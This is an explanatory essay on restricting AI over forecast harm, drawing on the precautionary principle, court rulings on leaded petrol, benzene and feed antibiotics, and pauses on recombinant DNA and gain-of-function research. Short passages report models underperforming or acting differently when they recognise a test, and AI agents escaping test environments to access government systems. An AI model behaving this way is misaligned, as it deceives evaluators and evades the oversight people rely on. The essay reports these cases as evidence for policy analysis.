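# Restricting AI on Forecast Harm: Precedents, Recent Cases and the Quality of the Forecast

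## What it means to restrict AI before harm occurs

Governments and companies sometimes restrict a technology because of harm they expect it to cause, before it has caused any. Most product safety work starts with an injury. If some of a manufacturer's space heaters catch fire, a regulator can count the fires, trace them to a faulty switch and order a recall. But suppose an AI company's testers believe an unreleased model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The model has not harmed anyone, and if the company or a government keeps it off the market, it may never do so, whether or not the testers were right.

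The heater is a case of demonstrated harm, which has already occurred and which investigators can trace to the technology, while the unreleased model is a case of forecast harm, which someone predicts from present evidence. The law has many tools for demonstrated harm. Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, lists recall powers, lawsuits and consumer protection rules, and argues that these generally work better than restrictions imposed in advance, because people learn how to make a technology safe mostly by using it and watching it fail. On this view, a new technology should be allowed until someone proves it harmful.

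Those tools assume that somebody can find the cause of the damage and recall the product, and both can be difficult with AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence prepared with over 100 experts, notes that responsibility for an AI harm may be spread across the firm that trained the model, the firms that built products on it and the people who used them. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Those copies cannot be recalled the way a manufacturer can recall heaters.

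### From conjecture to injury

The table sets out the steps between a harm being possible and the harm having happened, using cyberattacks as the example. The half-hour and 77% figures come from Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025. The other entries are invented examples.

| Evidence | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectured capability | An argument that a future system could do something dangerous | A researcher reasons that a model good at writing software will also be good at breaking it |
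| Extrapolated capability | A trend that reaches the dangerous ability if it continues | In one year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour, and someone extends the line |
| Demonstrated capability | A system did the thing in a test | In a competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software |
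| Attempted misuse | Someone tried to do damage with it | A developer catches a criminal group preparing an attack with its model and closes the account |
| Demonstrated harm | Damage occurred and investigators traced it | A hospital loses its records to an attack that used AI-written code |

There are AI risks at each of these steps. When Bengio and colleagues surveyed them, AI-assisted fraud and fake intimate images had well-documented victims, although there was no good data on how many. Experiments gave strong evidence for the risk of manipulation by AI, and some real use had been documented. Concern about loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, rested on laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities.

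The classification of a risk can also change quickly. In November 2026 the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Those escapes fall short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, but an official who had classed the risk as theoretical in February would have had to reclassify it by the autumn.

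### Why a test does not settle the matter

It is tempting to draw the line at the test: before it there is speculation, after it there is proof. But what a test proves is a capability, and getting from there to harm takes a further forecast about who will use the model and with what result. One rough way to see this is to write the chance of harm as a product, with each factor taken on the assumption that the ones before it hold:

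chance of harm = chance the model has the ability × chance someone tries to misuse it × chance the attempt succeeds

If, for illustration, each of the three factors has a probability of 50%, the chance of harm is 12.5%. If a test then shows that the model has the ability, the first factor rises to 100% and the chance of harm doubles to 25%. The other two factors are still as uncertain as before.

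For real AI risks, those two factors are often hard to estimate. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that people may know an AI system can assist with certain cyber tasks without being able to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. The same skill is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, since a defender can use it to find a flaw first and fix it. With biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to say how much the need for materials still holds back someone who already has the instructions. Marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, also matters. If a search engine gives the same help, withholding the model prevents very little harm.

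The first factor is also sometimes less certain than test results suggest. Models sometimes reach the right answer on multiple-choice tests by shortcuts, which makes them look more able than they are. They also sometimes underperform, or recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which hides abilities they have. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. This evidence is hard to classify, since nobody had demonstrated the capability either.

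The heater recall involves a forecast too. Most of the recalled heaters have never burned anything, and the regulator is predicting that some of them would, based on the number of fires per thousand heaters. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé use the word "risk" when people can estimate both how likely an event is and how bad it would be, as they can here, and "uncertainty" when they cannot reliably estimate one or the other. Much of the argument about AI concerns uncertainty in that sense. It is therefore usually more helpful to ask how much of the path from capability to injury is still guesswork than to ask whether the harm is forecast or demonstrated.

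### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments will soon be able to stop guessing about AI's harms, and call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. The best AI systems improve from month to month while major legislation typically takes years, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold much of the information a regulator would want. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel made the same point in July 2026, saying that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but that clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

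Restricting AI needlessly and failing to restrict it in time may not be equally bad in a given case. A lot depends on which mistake people can undo. Publishing a model's weights is permanent. A needless restriction is easier to reverse on paper, but it can be hard to remove in practice. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations. Bengio and colleagues also worry that early action can entrench measures that do not work. Giving restrictions an expiry date would partly address this problem.

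Waiting does not in itself produce evidence. If developers keep their test results and nobody has to report incidents, a government can wait for years and learn little. A duty to disclose therefore partly resolves the dilemma, since it restricts developers only lightly and helps the government learn whether it needs to do more. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe another approach, from a guide for policymakers produced with the Montreal institute Mila, which is to reduce society's vulnerabilities and limit how far harm can spread, so that errors in estimating its probability matter less.

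### The precautionary principle

The best-known proposed rule for acting before harm occurs is the precautionary principle, the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the science is settled. It has a precursor in German environmental policy of the 1970s. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, noted variations on it in at least fourteen international documents, and these variations are incompatible.

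Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This leaves open which measures to take and whether any are worth their cost. Sunstein considers the weak form a truism, though a useful one against private groups that demand unambiguous proof of harm before they will accept any rule.

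The strong form goes much further. Scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 declared that whoever proposes an activity should carry the burden of proof. For AI, this would mean that a developer has to prove a model safe before releasing it.

The standard objection, made by Sunstein (2010) in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, is that the strong form of the precautionary principle "condemns the very steps that it requires", because restrictions create risks of their own. Withholding from the public a model that finds software flaws keeps it from criminals, but also from the people who defend hospital networks. A rule against every step that might do harm therefore forbids both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they fix on one vivid danger, neglect how probable it is, and forget what they give up by avoiding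 it.

Kolt, a legal scholar writing on rare and extreme AI disasters, draws nearly the opposite lesson from human psychology. Kolt argues that people, including lawmakers, systematically overlook unlikely catastrophes, so the cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give worst-case outcomes more weight. Both biases may well be real, but neither is evidence of how likely a particular disaster is.

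Sachs has defended the strong form, replying that it requires those who create a risk to research it and justify it before harm occurs, not to eliminate all risk. Sunstein grants that everything depends on what the party with the burden has to show, and much of the disagreement is about this. If a developer must prove that nothing bad can happen, Sunstein's objection succeeds. For AI it succeeds completely, because computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues report. But the developer might only have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Some models would pass that test and others would fail, so the rule would not be paralysing.

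Thierer wants the reverse default, but the two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Thierer accepts strict advance controls where the potential harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. Because Thierer joins these conditions with "or", a catastrophe that is possible but not probable might qualify, although Thierer also insists that critics prove the risk by properly weighing costs and benefits.

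### The range of restrictions

Bans get most of the attention in these arguments, but they are only the far end of a range. From mildest to strictest, it runs roughly as follows:

- Disclosure: the developer must tell a regulator or the public what it knows, for instance its test results or any serious incidents.
- Testing: the developer or an outside body must examine the model for dangerous abilities before release.
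- Staged access: a limited group of users gets the model first, or everyone reaches it through the developer's own online service, where the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts.
- Licence: nobody may release, sell or export the model without permission.
- Pause: development or release stops for a set time, or until the developer meets a condition.
- Ban: it stops with no end date.

The order is approximate, because a licence that the authority never grants amounts to a ban, and a two-week pause may cost a company less than a year of compulsory testing.

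Sunstein proposed matching the response to the strength of the evidence under the weak form of the precautionary principle. Weak evidence of harm might support only further research, stronger evidence might support public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might support regulatory controls. Several AI companies have adopted a comparable idea in their own policies. They set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which further safeguards or restrictions apply. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's policy is not to release a model it rates as high risk and to stop developing one it rates as critical.

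But the strength of the evidence cannot alone determine how strict a restriction should be. A plausible guess about a pandemic may justify a stricter restriction than firm proof of a nuisance. A model whose weights anyone can download also calls for more caution before release than one the company can switch off.

*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports on AI, found that the reports largely left out the option of slowing or refusing AI. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, attributes this kind of gap to lawmakers' choice of risk regulation. Under that method, lawmakers typically assume that people will adopt a technology despite its harms, and then try to fix it. The US federal government has gone further at least once, in June 2026, when its order took two models of the AI company Anthropic offline.

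### Wise, lawful and legitimate

In disputes over restrictions like that one, people tend to confuse whether the restriction is wise, whether it is lawful and whether it is legitimate. A restriction is wise if it prevents more harm than it causes, counting the benefits people go without. It is lawful if the authority had the power under existing law and used it as the law requires. It is legitimate if those who impose it have the right to do so, which takes lawful authority, fair procedure and reasons that the authority can give to the people it restricts.

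Whether a restriction is sensible, lawful and legitimate are separate questions, and their answers can differ. The UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its AI Security Institute relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. A British minister with excellent evidence against a model could therefore be right to want it stopped but have no clear power to do so. An official elsewhere might have the necessary power and use it on the basis of a worthless forecast. A company can also challenge the legitimacy of a sensible, lawful restriction if it is given neither the reasons nor a hearing.

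Legitimacy also concerns who decides which risks society should accept. The committee held that these decisions must rest with Government, accountable to Parliament. In practice developers make many of them, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking those decisions before a release. Kaminski warns that risk regulation can make policy decisions look technical, a warning that applies to both regulators and companies. For example, a test may show that a model gives a novice some help towards a weapon, but it can't determine how much help is too much.

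The quality of the forecast affects whether a restriction is wise. It affects whether the restriction is lawful to the extent that a statute or court makes it relevant. Whether it affects legitimacy is open to dispute. On one view, called public justification, coercion must be backed by reasons that the people subject to it could accept, and a poor forecast may not provide any.

The same questions apply to a court ruling on leaded petrol and an order against an AI model. What harm did people predict, and where did their evidence fall between conjecture and observed injury? Who decided? What did they restrict, and for how long? Could the people affected challenge the decision, and before whom? What happened afterwards is the easiest part to misread, because if the harm never came, the forecast may have been wrong or the restriction may have worked.

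## What courts have required of predicted danger: leaded petrol, benzene and antibiotics in feed

Courts were judging forecasts of harm long before AI. Typically, a regulator restricts a product because it expects the product to cause harm, the manufacturers sue, and judges decide how much the regulator needed to know. Rulings on leaded petrol, benzene and antibiotics in animal feed gave three different answers. In each case, the regulator understood part of how the harm would occur and was guessing at the rest.

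### Leaded petrol

American fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more efficiently. By the mid-1970s about 90% of the country's petrol contained it, and car exhausts produced roughly 90% of the lead in the air. The manufacturers accepted that large amounts of lead are poisonous and that people breathe some in. They disputed whether exhausts added enough to matter, since everyone already took in lead from food and many city children also took it in from flaking paint.

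In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that lead from exhaust presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. It ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The EPA acted under a section of the Clean Air Act that covers fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued, arguing that the section required proof that lead from petrol, by itself, caused actual harm. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set the rule aside in 1974. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1976).

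The majority began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger", which doesn't require actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. The judges also rejected the companies' fallback argument that harm must at least be probable. They held that danger combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so the worse the harm, the smaller the chance that justifies acting. On this approach, a one in ten chance of 100 deaths and a one in a thousand chance of 10,000 deaths are about equally dangerous, since each averages ten deaths. The judges relied on *Reserve Mining*, a 1975 case in which another appeals court ruled against a company that was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. That court based its ruling on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that drinking the waste caused cancer, and gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was fairly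 remote.

The majority also thought it made no sense to consider lead from petrol alone. Someone might have 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from breathing city air, which is harmless by itself, but another 30 from food would bring the total to 60, a definite threat to health.

The EPA had several kinds of evidence on how much airborne lead people absorb, all of it imperfect. It had calculated that the air in parts of large cities could raise an average adult's blood lead to 40 micrograms, the level it treated as a warning sign. Some results from population studies supported this, but none of those studies had measured what people ate. Two small laboratory experiments did account for diet, and their subjects absorbed about as much lead from the air as the EPA's calculations predicted. The majority found this evidence sufficient, reasoning that many inconclusive studies that agree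 can support a conclusion that none of them could support alone.

Waiting would not have settled the matter quickly. Lead from exhaust had been at those levels for no more than 20 years, so nobody had yet been exposed to them for a lifetime. Everyone breathed it, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses.

The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the EPA's decision had a rational basis in a record of over 10,000 pages, not whether it was right, and said it might well have upheld a decision to leave lead alone. It would not accept a decision based on "hunches or wild guesses". Four of the nine judges thought this standard too lenient, and Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) remarked on how deeply the two sides differed.

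The Clean Air Act also dealt with one of Sunstein's worries about precaution, that restrictions create risks of their own. Before the EPA could ban an additive outright, it had to find that its replacement would not be equally dangerous.

Later evidence confirmed the forecast. Average blood lead in the US fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, largely because refiners removed lead from petrol, although food canners also stopped using lead solder. Researchers also found that lead damages children's intelligence at levels far below 40 micrograms. US health authorities now flag a child whose blood lead reaches about 3.5 micrograms.

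### Benzene

Benzene is an ingredient of petrol and many industrial products. By 1976 studies had shown that it causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, already limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 part per million, predicting that this would prevent some cases of leukaemia.

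OSHA had very little evidence about benzene exposures as low as 10 parts per million. The best was a Dow Chemical study that found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected. The three had apparently never breathed more than 9 parts per million. But the researchers did not attribute the deaths to benzene, because all three workers had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and because no workers with much heavier exposure had died of leukaemia.

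OSHA relied on a general policy for carcinogens. It assumed that no amount was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as the affected industries could manage. When it proposed the new limit, it did not ask for comments on whether 10 parts per million was dangerous. OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

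In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that a "safe" workplace, the statute's term, need not be free of risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. Before changing the limit, OSHA therefore had to show that benzene at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

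Stevens illustrated "significant" risk with two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to set the threshold between them.

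"More likely than not" applies to whether a significant risk exists, but the harm itself can be very unlikely for any one person. An agency that is 60% sure a chemical kills one worker in a thousand has met the burden.

These passages are less authoritative than their fame suggests, because only three of the nine justices signed the part that contains them. Justice Powell joined most of the rest. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had given the Secretary of Labor too little guidance, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, accused the plurality of ignoring the statute's plain meaning.

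The Supreme Court expressly gave no opinion on what the evidence could have supported, so its ruling was not a finding that benzene was safe at 10 parts per million. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is far closer to Stevens's one in a thousand than to one in a billion. The rule might have survived if OSHA had adopted this estimate and explained why the risk was significant. Instead, OSHA rejected the estimate, said that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely, and relied on its policy.

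The plurality also allowed OSHA to act on incomplete science, using cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientific thought backed them. OSHA could also require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and tighten the limit if the results showed it was too high. The justices left open whether the benefits of a rule must justify its cost. A year later the Supreme Court upheld limits on cotton dust that OSHA had set without weighing costs against benefits.

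OSHA brought back the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, estimating that the leukaemia risk at 10 parts per million was far above one in a thousand over a working life. The original forecast had therefore been sound, and the demand for a better justification delayed workers' protection by years. But the test has also screened out weaker cases. According to a Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Labor applied it to dust in cottonseed mills in 1985 and found too little evidence of a significant risk. The medical experts had unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health, partly to collect the missing evidence.

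### Antibiotics in animal feed

European farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, and the resistance would pass to people and make important medicines useless. In December 1998 the Council, which represents EU governments, banned four of these antibiotics. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The Council called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

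Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the dispute over the evidence. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin on the basis of a laboratory report. According to that report, there was no acute threat because Danish doctors were not yet using the related human drugs. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish data, found no immediate risk in Denmark and said the data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread to people. The committee replied that the experiment added nothing new, but the Council banned virginiamycin across the EU anyway.

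Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, to annul the ban, and lost in September 2002. The judges held that the authorities did not have to wait for conclusive proof, but that a ban may not rest on a purely hypothetical risk, or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". In the companion ruling on another of the four drugs, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the court held that the scientific data available at the time must adequately back up the risk. It also held that the authorities may not insist on zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm.

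The judges held that independent experts whose work is open to inspection must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. The political authority then decides how much risk society should accept, and may consider whether the harm could be reversed. Segnana reports that the Council could overrule its scientific committee because the committee had no democratic mandate. But the Council had to give reasons that were at least as scientifically rigorous as the committee's.

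The court was less rigorous about Alpharma's drug, bacitracin zinc, on which the committee had given no opinion. The judges let the Council rely on what scientists knew about similar antibiotics, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Relying on similar drugs is close to the kind of general policy that led American judges to strike down the benzene limit.

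The companies also had limited means of challenging the ban. In 1999 the court's president refused to suspend it while the cases went on because, according to a Court of Justice of the European Union press release, a transfer of resistance could not be ruled out and its consequences would be very serious. Alpharma also complained that it had not had a proper hearing. The Court of First Instance replied that the right to be heard applies to proceedings against a particular person, not to general legislation, even when it singles out a company in practice.

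European judges sometimes rule against the regulator. In a case about appetite-suppressing drugs, the Court of First Instance annulled European Commission decisions because the Commission had relied on the same data as in an earlier decision and had not changed its view of acceptable risk. In *Monsanto Agricoltura* (2003), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the rule against acting on hypothetical risks also applied to national governments. Italy had suspended foods made from genetically modified maize. The court held that Italy could act provisionally, but only with specific evidence and as complete a risk assessment as the circumstances allowed.

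The outcome of the antibiotics ban is less clear than the outcomes for lead and benzene. Resistance to virginiamycin in bacteria from Danish chickens fell once farmers stopped using it, so that part of the forecast was right. It is much harder to say how many patients the ban helped. In the US, where farmers could still use the drug, *Risk Assessment of Streptogramin Resistance in Enterococcus faecium* (Claycamp and Hooberman, 2004) was still a draft for comment six years after the EU acted.

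### How the tests differ

| | Leaded petrol | Benzene | Feed antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must show | A significant risk, with likelihood weighed against severity | A significant risk at the existing limit, more likely than not | A risk that available science supports, above the level the authority will accept |
| Who must show it | The EPA | OSHA | The EU institutions, after an expert assessment |
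| How far judges defer | Very far: the decision needs a rational basis | Less: the agency must make the required finding and support it with substantial evidence | Far on substance, where only a manifest error counts, but less on procedure |

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes, because the judges were interpreting "endanger" in one law and "safe" in the other. A legislature that wants regulators to act early can therefore say so in the statute. It can also reverse the burden of proof by requiring companies to show that their products are safe, as Stevens noted Congress had done for some toxic substances.

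Without such a law, none of these courts made the company prove safety or required the authority to wait for an injury. The courts' deference to the authorities probably mattered as much as the wording of the tests. A court that would have upheld either decision on lead is a weak check on bad forecasts, so its approval is weak evidence that a forecast is good.

### Applying these rulings to AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They reason that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers threats to human existence as well as to the environment. They combine this with states' duty under human rights law to protect life, and conclude that states must act on a threat to everyone's life even though scientists disagree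 about how likely it is. They concede that most experts who warn of extinction do not think it probable, and base their argument on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero".

The courts described here required more than that. The European judges rejected zero risk as a standard because no product can meet it. The approach in the petrol case looks more promising, since it lets severity make up for low probability, but it would let a regulator justify nearly anything by citing extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so even a one in a million chance of extinction comes to 8,000 deaths on average. The separate requirement that the forecast rest on more than a guess prevents this, and the argument for a duty needs to meet that requirement too.

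It is debatable whether a forecast of AI catastrophe would meet the courts' standard. *Reserve Mining* shows that judges will sometimes accept an unproved theory if it is scientifically respectable and the harm is grave, and many prominent AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously. But lead and benzene had already injured people at high doses, and scientists had already observed resistant bacteria. Bengio and colleagues found only laboratory studies and theory on AI systems escaping human control. Forecasts about cyberattacks would be easier to defend in court, because a regulator can point to what models have done in tests and to attacks that people already carry out.

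These rulings give much stronger support to a power to act than to a duty to act. In the petrol case, a court had ordered the EPA to decide within 30 days whether to regulate lead, but left the decision itself to the agency. European law goes somewhat further. In *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, Leonelli (2020) treats the precautionary principle as a limit on the discretion of EU institutions. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat at Sweden's request, though it ruled under detailed pesticide legislation. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content. Even a duty to act on AI could be met by quite mild measures.

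Kaminski argues that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify. Benzene was one, because inspectors could measure it in the air and statisticians could count deaths at each level. AI ability has no agreed unit like parts per million, and nobody has a curve relating it to deaths. Kaminski is concerned less with extinction than with harms that regulators overlook because they are hard to count, especially harms to marginalised people, but the point applies to both.

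A lack of exact numbers does not rule out regulation. The Benzene plurality said OSHA had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm, and the European court in the antibiotics case allowed action where a full risk assessment was impossible. Kaminski also distinguishes the heavily quantitative regulation that developed in the US between the 1960s and 1980s from other kinds. The National Environmental Policy Act, for instance, makes US agencies study and publish the environmental effects of their plans, as a form of democratic oversight. A similar duty for AI would not require anyone to calculate the probability of a disaster.

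Judges have more to decide about stricter measures when the regulator lacks numbers. A regulator that cannot say whether a model's risk is nearer one in a thousand or one in a billion has to persuade them in some other way that the risk is significant, and the result may depend mainly on how far they are willing to defer. The benzene plurality's suggestion about medical tests could help. A regulator could restrict only the models for which it has good evidence of danger, require testing and incident reports for models where the evidence falls just short, and extend the restriction to them if the reports justify it.

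## Pauses on biological research: recombinant DNA, gain-of-function and mirror life

Leaded petrol, benzene and feed antibiotics were all in use when regulators restricted them, and their makers challenged the restrictions in court. Biologists have sometimes paused research much earlier, before there was a product to sell, and scientists in the field have often asked for the pause themselves. One of these pauses produced an unusually explicit argument about probabilities, in which two sides started from the same accident records and reached estimates that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

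### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. The bacteria were usually a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a strain carrying a toxin gene, an antibiotic-resistance gene or DNA from a tumour virus might infect a laboratory worker and spread.

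In 1973 scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of recombinant DNA. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed a tumour-virus experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off giving bacteria toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes they did not naturally carry, and growing DNA from animal viruses in bacteria. They admitted that they were judging potential risk and had little data. They had no power to enforce the request, but scientists seem to have complied.

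Berg, the biochemist Maxine Singer and others then brought about 140 people, mostly biologists but with some lawyers and physicians, to the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The participants replaced the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to each experiment's estimated risk, from ordinary good practice for minimal risk to sealed laboratories for high risk. For riskier work they also wanted bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. They deferred a few experiments, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

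In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines for every institution that took its money. Researchers soon found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonised the human gut poorly. When an NIH team put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

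The forecast about recombinant DNA was probably too pessimistic, since the feared epidemics did not occur even after the NIH loosened its rules and the work grew enormously. But the mistake did little harm because the full moratorium lasted only about seven months. The rules that followed were graded, so officials could relax them one class of experiment at a time.

Asilomar was weaker on legitimacy. Most of the people who wrote the rules would also have to follow them, and they concentrated on laboratory accidents, leaving aside deliberate misuse and the ethics of genetic engineering. Some local residents wanted a say, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of residents recommended letting them proceed with extra precautions.

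The guidelines have lasted nearly 50 years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research.

### Two pauses on gain-of-function research

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Scientists do it to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. About 60% of the people known to have caught natural H5N1 had died.

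In January 2012, after a US advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers in full, flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. Casadevall and Shenk called the pause "a historic moment for science" in *The H5N1 Moratorium Controversy and Debate*. According to Medical News Today, the pause was still in place after both papers had appeared in full in May and June. The researchers ended it in January 2013, saying that governments had had time to review their rules, but that colleagues in countries that had not yet decided on conditions, including the US, should keep waiting.

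The US government began the next pause in October 2014, after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed earlier that year that its staff had mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. The government stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers who already had public or private funding for such projects to pause them voluntarily.

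The pause did not cover tests on naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to enhance the viruses, and agency heads could exempt urgent work. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) counted 18 affected NIH projects among more than 250 on these viruses in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Researchers could negotiate with the NIH over whether their projects met the definition, and the NIH later let roughly half of the affected projects go ahead. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall still objected to the pause's "vagueness and costs" in a comment collected in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022).

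The pause was meant to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, supported it on those terms. They wanted a quantitative assessment and published a rough calculation to show that one was possible.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Their calculation, for work on a virulent flu virus that spreads easily, goes as follows:

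1. Infection. US laboratories handling dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. Four divided by 2,044 is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
2. Spread. The chance that one infected worker sets off a pandemic is between 5% and 60%. A simulation published as *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* had given 10% to 20%.
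3. Pandemic. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
4. Deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of humanity. With seven billion people and a death rate of 1% to 60% among the infected, the toll would be about 17 million to 1.6 billion. (Lipsitch and Inglesby printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, but their own inputs do not multiply out to that.)
5. Expected deaths. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by its toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby arrived at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

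An expected toll is an average, and in almost every year the actual toll would be zero. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used a second set of records, in which workers at a US government institute had three infections in 634,500 hours. This infection rate, about 1% per full-time worker per year, raised the expected toll to between 10,000 and over 10 million deaths per worker-year.

They said these figures might be too high, partly because most laboratories doing this work take extra precautions and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. They also thought the figures could be too low. The 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, because nobody had published separate totals, so the true accident rate at level 3 must be higher than 0.2%.

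### Once every 33 billion years

Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, which used the same accident reports but adjusted them for the viruses under study and the precautions at Erasmus MC, where ten people had access to the facility. He started from a rate of fewer than one viral infection per 70,000 worker-years. Allowing for the laboratory's equipment, vaccination and antiviral drugs, he lowered this to one per ten million worker-years, or one infection in a million years for the ten people with access. He then cut the chance of onward spread from 5–60% to at most 0.003%. The result was fewer than one spreading infection every 33 billion years, which he called negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

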